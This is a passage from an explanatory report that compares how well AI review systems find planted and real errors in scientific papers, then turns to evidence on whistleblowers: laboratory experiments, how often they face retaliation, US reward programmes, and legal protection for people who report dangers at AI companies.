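Later tests are larger. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 real errors that researchers had admitted in 83 of their own papers. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 mathematical errors from that collection to test Google's tool, PAT, which divides a paper into sections and checks each one separately. Other researchers planted errors in papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, put 90 into copies of their own published papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review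 Work?*, put 100 into ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

| Test | Errors | Most found by one system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real | 21% (OpenAI's o3) | 94% of flags matched no listed error |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted | 60% (a checker built on GPT-5) | 17% of a sample of flags were wrong |
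| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real, mathematical | 90% (PAT) | Not reported for this test |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted | 71% (GPT-5.5) | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% (Skepthical, the team's own system) | 3% of flags |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% (GPT-5.5) | 13% of flags |

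AI systems have clearly improved, but the rise from 21% to 90% exaggerates how much. Jayaram and colleagues tested only mathematical errors and accepted any equivalent description of an error, while Son and colleagues also required the right location. The papers dated from 2024 or later, so a 2026 model may have seen some of the retractions in its training data. Litvak made a fairer comparison by giving different model versions the same papers. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 56 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 71. But Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the 59 caught by the older Opus 4.6. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors mean little.

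The instructions can matter as much as the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without PAT, found 55% of the 29 mathematical errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the same model caught 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 37% when given detailed instructions on what to check. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), telling two open models to verify the paper raised their detection rate from 12% to 22%.

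Zubeldia and colleagues also planted false accounts of what other papers had found. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, which has to download the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Similarly, the SEC's examiners could have checked Madoff's trades against outside records but didn't.

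False alarms are harder to measure than missed errors. Son and colleagues counted every flag that matched no listed error as false, assuming that the papers contained few other mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. Their checker flagged something in 99% of 2,500 published AI papers, and members of the team confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined. The examined flags came only from papers with at least one possibly serious flag, and most of the confirmed mistakes were minor.

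Checking whether a paper has errors is useless as a screen if nearly every paper contains some. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models found "clear errors" in most of the published articles they examined, and one of them did so in almost all. A useful system has to show which mistakes matter, and Bianchi's checker and the human experts only partly agreed on which ones did. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as possibly serious and the experts rated 86, with 62 rated that way by both.

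Someone also has to read the tools' comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the others were right. Google let authors use PAT before submitting papers to two computer science conferences, then surveyed them. At the more theoretical conference, only 56% found its comments mostly or entirely factual, but 12% reported that it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At the other conference, the figures were 65% and 35%. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer the survey.

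In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers directly with human ones. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, rather than testing whether reviewers could find planted errors. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI systems made more incorrect points than that reviewer, but about a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human had.

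Two AI reviewers also raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so adding a second AI system brings in fewer new criticisms than adding a second person. Litvak's results suggest that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. Pooling every system's comments raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the misses had been unrelated, the 11 systems would almost certainly have caught all 100.

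In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case he removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system pointed this out. Kelsey's objection to thalidomide was also about missing evidence.

### Predicting that one would report

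In *To Defy or Not to Defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) tested how many people would report a potentially harmful study. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier version had made people panic and hallucinate. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement to recruit others without mentioning the dangers. Students could also report the study to a university research committee by filling in a form. The researchers described the same situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would do and what a typical student would do.

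| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for a typical student | What 149 students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report the study, but fewer than one in ten did. The students were more realistic about other people than about themselves, but still far too optimistic. Since 14 of 149 students reported the study, the true rate is plausibly between about 6% and 15%, far below either prediction. The researchers found no significant personality differences between those who obeyed and those who reported, though 14 people are too few to reveal any but large differences. An employer therefore learns little about what its staff will do from a survey in which most say they would report wrongdoing.

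### Payment and public judgement

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a laboratory game to study what makes people more willing to report wrongdoing. Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the law in a way that benefited the firm and cost the public money, and employees could report it. The economists varied whether a report earned a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower, and how much the public knew about the harm.

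In one experiment, rewards made reporting more likely. The experiment found little sign that payment drove out moral motives by making an honest act look greedy, as some economists and psychologists have worried it would. Public judgement increased reporting when the public understood the harm and reduced it when the public did not.

Rewards and public judgement could together affect whether an employee reports harm. Suppose reporting costs the employee the equivalent of $10, a reward pays $6, and public judgement feels like gaining $5 if people understand the harm and losing $5 if they do not. With an informed public, the reward turns a loss of $5 into a gain of $1, so the employee reports. With an uninformed public, the reward only reduces the loss from $15 to $9, so the employee stays silent. Either a larger reward or a better-informed public could change that decision.

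The result fits Wirecard's history, in which opinion turned in the critics' favour only when the missing money became public. The effect of rewards also fits the evidence from US healthcare, where employees could claim part of the money recovered and exposed a high share of frauds.

### What laboratory stakes leave out

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the harm that some real whistleblowers suffered for reporting. A student in Amsterdam risked an awkward moment with an experimenter, while Tyler Shultz faced a costly fight with Theranos's lawyers. For this reason alone, people would probably report less often at work than in the laboratory.

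Other differences suggest that employees would report more often than the students did. The students had only minutes to decide and no colleagues to consult, and some may have doubted that a university would run such a study. Perez had months to check the Duke predictors, which were already being used to choose patients' treatment. The 9.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many employees report wrongdoing.

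The experiments also made the wrongdoing obvious, whereas employees often have to work out whether there is any. Perez thought at first that a formal investigation was unnecessary, and O'Toole did not initially suspect fraud in the mouse antibody data. In the planted-error studies, nobody pointed out the faults, and most reviewers missed most of them. Some of Potti's co-authors who raised no concern may have noticed nothing, and others may have noticed problems and kept quiet. The experiments make both explanations plausible but can't show how many co-authors each one fits.

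## What happens to critics, and what protection and payment change

People who report their employers can lose their jobs, but estimates of how often they are harmed differ, partly because researchers study different groups. Most famous whistleblowers were punished for reporting, but surveys that include lesser-known ones find that serious harm is less common.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker recorded 58 details about each of 30 whistleblowers, mostly from interviews and news reports. They found that 17 suffered retaliation and could not tell whether three others did, so the share is between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common form, affecting at least 27%, followed by unfair dismissal, which affected at least 20%. Four people received death threats.

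Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of whistleblowers and helped those of 17% to 30%. Erin Brockovich, who investigated a California utility as an outsider, earned $2.5 million from the resulting settlement and became a well-known campaigner.

The famous whistleblowers tended to report to managers first and to outside bodies later. Studying only famous cases probably exaggerates this pattern, because a problem that a manager quietly fixes doesn't reach the newspapers. However, Beri and Baker cite a study of less famous whistleblowers that found the same pattern.

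The retaliation figure could be too high or too low because it comes from well-known whistleblowers. Retaliation attracts news coverage, so lists of notable whistleblowers may include too many people who suffered it. These lists also leave out people whose reports achieved nothing, and those people may have fared worse. With a sample of only 30, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly lie between 39% and 73%, even if the 30 had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers.

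Collections of AI cases have similar weaknesses. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, identified more than 70 cases and has published 22, only six of which name the whistleblower. It invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment on its accounts. Four of the six named whistleblowers complained internally before going outside their companies. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, has won two legal cases. Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, still worked at Microsoft in March 2026.

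### Researchers who reported colleagues

The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1995* (1996) summarises a survey of 68 people who had reported misconduct in federally funded health research. The survey was not limited to famous or successful whistleblowers, and it included some whose allegations investigators did not uphold. Of the 68, 69% had suffered at least one bad consequence, and 25% had suffered a serious one, such as losing a position or missing out on tenure, a promotion or a pay rise. People suffered whether or not investigators upheld their allegations. Respondents most often blamed university officials for the worst consequences.

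Even so, about 62% thought reporting had made no overall difference to their careers and lives, and 28% thought it had done harm. Sixty-eight percent said they would report misconduct again, and another 12% said they probably would.

The people they accused could suffer too. Among the researchers the office had cleared, 17% reported comparable losses, and the gap between 25% and 17% could easily be due to chance in groups this small. *The fallout*, which compares whistleblowers with cleared researchers, found that most people in both groups reported little long-run effect on their careers, but the cleared researchers fared worse in mental health, physical health and self-esteem.

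The same paper recommends warning both groups that they are likely to suffer if the case becomes notorious or they hire a lawyer. Hiring a lawyer may partly be a result of the harm rather than a cause, because people in serious trouble are more likely to need one. Brookes also found that publicity greatly increased the share of suspect papers that journals corrected, so whistleblowers may have to choose between avoiding publicity and getting a paper corrected.

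Junior researchers have more to fear from reporting misconduct and do it less often. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, surveyed eight European universities and received accounts of alleged misconduct from 194 people. Among those with permanent jobs, 59% had reported it, compared with 31% of those on temporary contracts. Many temporary staff said they had kept quiet to protect their careers.

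Yet none of the temporary staff described a bad outcome from reporting, and only 7% of the permanent staff did. Many more said that nothing changed (55% of the temporary staff and 38% of the permanent staff).

The fear may still have been justified, because the people most likely to be punished may have stayed silent. Suppose that 100 junior researchers witness misconduct, and 50 of them have supervisors who would punish a report. If only 5 of those 50 report it, along with 25 of the 50 who have fair supervisors, then 5 of the 30 reporters (17%) are punished. If everyone had reported it, half would have been punished. People who had already left their universities also could not answer the survey, and only about 5% of eligible staff did.

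Pascal (2006) explains in *Complainant Issues in Research Misconduct* that US rules require universities to protect the positions and reputations of people who report research misconduct. This protection is weak because universities enforce it themselves. Under the Office of Research Integrity's 1995 guidelines, a university could answer a complaint of retaliation by appointing its own panel or agreeing to arbitration. If the university followed the procedure, the office did not review whether the decision was right. The survey respondents had blamed officials at these institutions for their worst treatment.

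In a Gallup survey of 2,212 scientists, described in the Office of Research Integrity's *Reporting Suspected Research Misconduct in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, 20% wrote that protecting whistleblowers was the most important way to encourage reporting. The *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) recommends that an independent ombuds office, separate from the officials who investigate misconduct, advise junior researchers on how to report safely. Advice alone may not help much. One doctoral student in the European survey took a complaint to an ombudsperson, felt that nobody believed her, and has reported nothing since.

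### Drug company employees who sued

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people whose *qui tam* suits against drug makers ended in settlements between 2001 and 2009. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had complained internally before suing, and 18 said the company had put pressure on them. Some got worse sales territories, others received threats or offers of money, and five lost their jobs. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and only two of the 22 still worked in the industry after the settlement.

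None of the four outsiders reported any pressure. If outsiders and insiders were equally likely to face it, a result this one-sided would occur in only about 1 in 200 samples. A company cannot fire or demote people it doesn't employ, but outsiders can still be threatened or sued, as the Data Colada bloggers and Brookes were.

All 26 received money, with a median of $3 million after taxes and lawyers' fees. The amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million. Most insiders thought the payment had not been worth what they went through, but 22 of the 26 still felt they had done something important.

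Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) called the sample biased because it included no prosecutors, drug manufacturers or unsuccessful whistleblowers. Leaving out unsuccessful whistleblowers probably understates the hardship, because people whose suits fail can suffer similar hardship and receive nothing. The objection is stronger about motives. All 26 whistleblowers said the reward had not motivated them to sue, but people who have received a large reward may prefer to deny that it motivated them, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge.

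### How the American reward programmes work

The False Claims Act covers false statements made to obtain or keep federal money. A private person can file a complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it from the accused organisation and the public while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join the suit. If the department joins, the suit almost always ends in a judgment or settlement against the defendant. If it declines, the person may continue alone, but such suits seldom recover much. The cases that Kesselheim and colleagues studied took an average of 4.9 years.

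The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010 after the Madoff scandal, works through tips instead of lawsuits. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the agency pays the whistleblower a share of the money it collects. If the agency does nothing, the whistleblower has no lawsuit to continue, so the programme would not have solved Markopolos's main problem, which was that the SEC did not act on his warnings about Madoff.

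| | False Claims Act | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim a reward | Employees and outsiders | Employees and outsiders |
| What they can report | False claims on federal money | Breaches of securities law |
| Where they report | Sealed complaint in federal court | Tip to the SEC, anonymous if a lawyer submits it |
| Share paid | 15–25% if the government joins, 25–30% if it does not | 10–30% |
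| Who can sue over retaliation | Employees, contractors and agents | Employees who have reported to the SEC |

Both programmes limit who can be paid. If several people sue over the same fraud under the False Claims Act, the first to file takes priority. The Act also generally blocks suits that repeat allegations already in the news, unless the person suing was the original source. The SEC usually refuses awards to auditors and compliance staff, whose job is to find wrongdoing, unless they first give the company time to act.

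Outsiders seldom use the False Claims Act against drug companies. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* examined 41 complaints by 55 whistleblowers. Fifty were sales representatives or managers, and five were doctors with no tie to the company.

### What Sholto David was paid for

Sholto David's suit against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute shows how the Act can reward an outside critic. Soon after his January 2024 blog post, Dana-Farber asked journals to retract six papers and correct dozens of others. Eugenie Reich, a Boston lawyer and former science journalist, suggested the suit, according to Grove (2026), *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud*.

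Duplicated images in a paper are not in themselves a false claim on the government, so the case had to connect them to federal money. The settlement did this in two ways. Researchers had spent money from six NIH grants on the work behind the 14 faulty papers, and another researcher had received four grants after submitting applications that discussed a faulty article without disclosing its faults.

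Dana-Farber paid $15 million in December 2025. David's share was 17.5%, or $2,625,000, which he shares with his lawyers, and the government kept the rest. The allowed range was 15% to 25%, or $2.25 million to $3.75 million. If he had only been a witness in a government investigation, he would have received nothing.

Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) reports that the case took 20 months, while lawyers usually expect such cases to take at least three years. Public evidence and the institute's cooperation probably sped it up. In a case separate from Potti's, Duke University paid $112.5 million over false research data. Joseph Thomas, the former laboratory technician who had sued, received $33.8 million, or 30%.

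David had published many of the errors he found before anyone suggested a lawsuit, so the reward cannot explain why he looked for them. It paid for the further work of linking papers to grants, which journals had no reason to do. It may also attract other critics. Reich, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told Grove that she now has more inquiries than she can handle, though she has an interest in saying so. Britain has no comparable route for a critic of its universities.

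### Whether rewards bring better tips

Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that represents companies, doubted that whistleblowers are indifferent to money and warned that rewards may encourage abusive lawsuits. It cited Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from drug-maker settlements announced in December 2010. The Act can therefore fund professional critics, but the example doesn't show that their claims were baseless, since the drug companies paid to settle them.

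Better evidence comes from comparing lawsuits filed under stronger and weaker financial incentives. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) does this for suits under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If most of the additional suits had been baseless, both shares should have fallen. The result fits the high share of healthcare frauds that employees expose. But a lawsuit needs a lawyer, and lawyers who are paid from the proceeds turn down weak cases. Anyone can send the SEC a tip for free, so the result may not apply there.

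The SEC's award figures don't show how many tips are true. Very few tips earn an award, but a true tip can earn nothing if, for example, the penalty was too small or the agency already knew. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips. If 40 people handled the nearly 25,000 tips that arrived in the 2024 financial year, each would have had about 625.

Whether extra tips help depends on how well an agency can sort the sound ones from the rest. Suppose an agency without rewards receives 1,000 tips, 200 of them sound, and that rewards raise this to 3,000 tips, 400 of them sound. An agency that can check every tip will find twice as many frauds, but one that can check only 1,000, chosen at random, will find about 133, down from 200. A reward programme without enough staff could therefore make detection worse.

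Beri and Baker argue that baseless tips do little harm to compliance if the agency rejects them. False accusations weaken compliance when they lead to fines, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. This argument covers the agency's final decision but not the burden an investigation puts on an innocent company.

Rewards may also discourage people from telling their employer. A manager who hears about a problem early can often fix it before it harms anyone, but an employee who hopes for a share of a large penalty gains by waiting and reporting outside the company. The SEC has tried to remove this incentive. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the tip as received on the date of the internal report, and the employee can receive an award if the company passes the information on. Using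 the company's reporting system can also increase the award.

The drug company suits support this reply to some extent. Although the False Claims Act rewards speed, 18 of the 22 insiders complained internally first, and only six of the 26 people interviewed had set out to bring a *qui tam* suit. But many of them learned about the Act from lawyers or friends, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how employees who know of the reward from the start would act. Some also found that the seal on their lawsuit didn't hide their identity, because their internal complaints had made them the obvious suspects.

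The same reward can leave an insider worse off and an outsider better off. If a suit has a one-in-four chance of earning $2 million, its expected reward is $500,000. An insider who would probably lose $1 million in future pay by suing needs another reason to sue, because the reward would only partly cover that loss. An outsider who keeps their job can expect to gain. For this reason, Kesselheim and colleagues suggest that payments should take account of how much each whistleblower contributed and suffered.

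### Who is protected when the danger is an AI model

Federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers, only protection for reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's law also covers dangers to the public, according to Sayidali and colleagues. AI employees often want to report dangers that no law forbids.

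California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule would help with the disputed 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, where the company holds most of the records that could explain them.

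In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and may go public if nobody acts in time or the public faces imminent danger. An employer that then punishes them must prove it had another justified reason.

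A proposal in the US Senate would go further on dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. The amendment would also protect contractors. Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December 2026, according to the Washington Sun.

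| Would the law protect a report by... | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a safety employee about a lawful but dangerous practice? | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of the AI Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| a contractor? | No | Yes, about a breach | Yes |
| an outside critic? | No | No | No |

Suppose a company stops testing whether its models can help attackers break into hospital computers, and a safety employee fears that this could cause about 20 deaths. If no law requires the test, the danger is too small for SB 53 to protect a report about it. But if the company promised the test in its published safety framework, dropping it breaks SB 53, and the employee can safely report the breach. So a company can reduce what its staff may safely report by promising less in its framework.

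The EU rules might protect the same employee, because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and dropping the test could breach that duty. Under the American proposal, the employee would not need to identify a breach. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic to count as "substantial and specific", but a court would still have to decide whether this danger was specific enough.

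AI companies hire outside firms to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. A tester at such a firm may know as much about a fault as the company's own safety staff, but SB 53 protects only the AI company's employees. It also leaves out employees who take their concerns to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, who are not on its list of recipients.

An outside critic such as the Midas Project has no job for these laws to protect. It risks a lawsuit or, if it tests models itself, a ban from using them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a rule that would protect outside evaluators from legal action for good-faith safety research. That would suit independent critics better than employment law.

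None of the three laws would pay anyone for a report. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI programme pay a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI staff may give up very high salaries. The size of the penalties matters at least as much as the share. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, about a sixth of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

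An AI company that misleads its investors about safety could face much larger penalties under securities law. Cassava and two of its former executives agreed to pay the SEC more than $40 million, and a tip that led to a penalty of that size would earn a reward of between $4 million and $12 million. The reward for reporting a danger could therefore depend on whether the company had misled investors about it.
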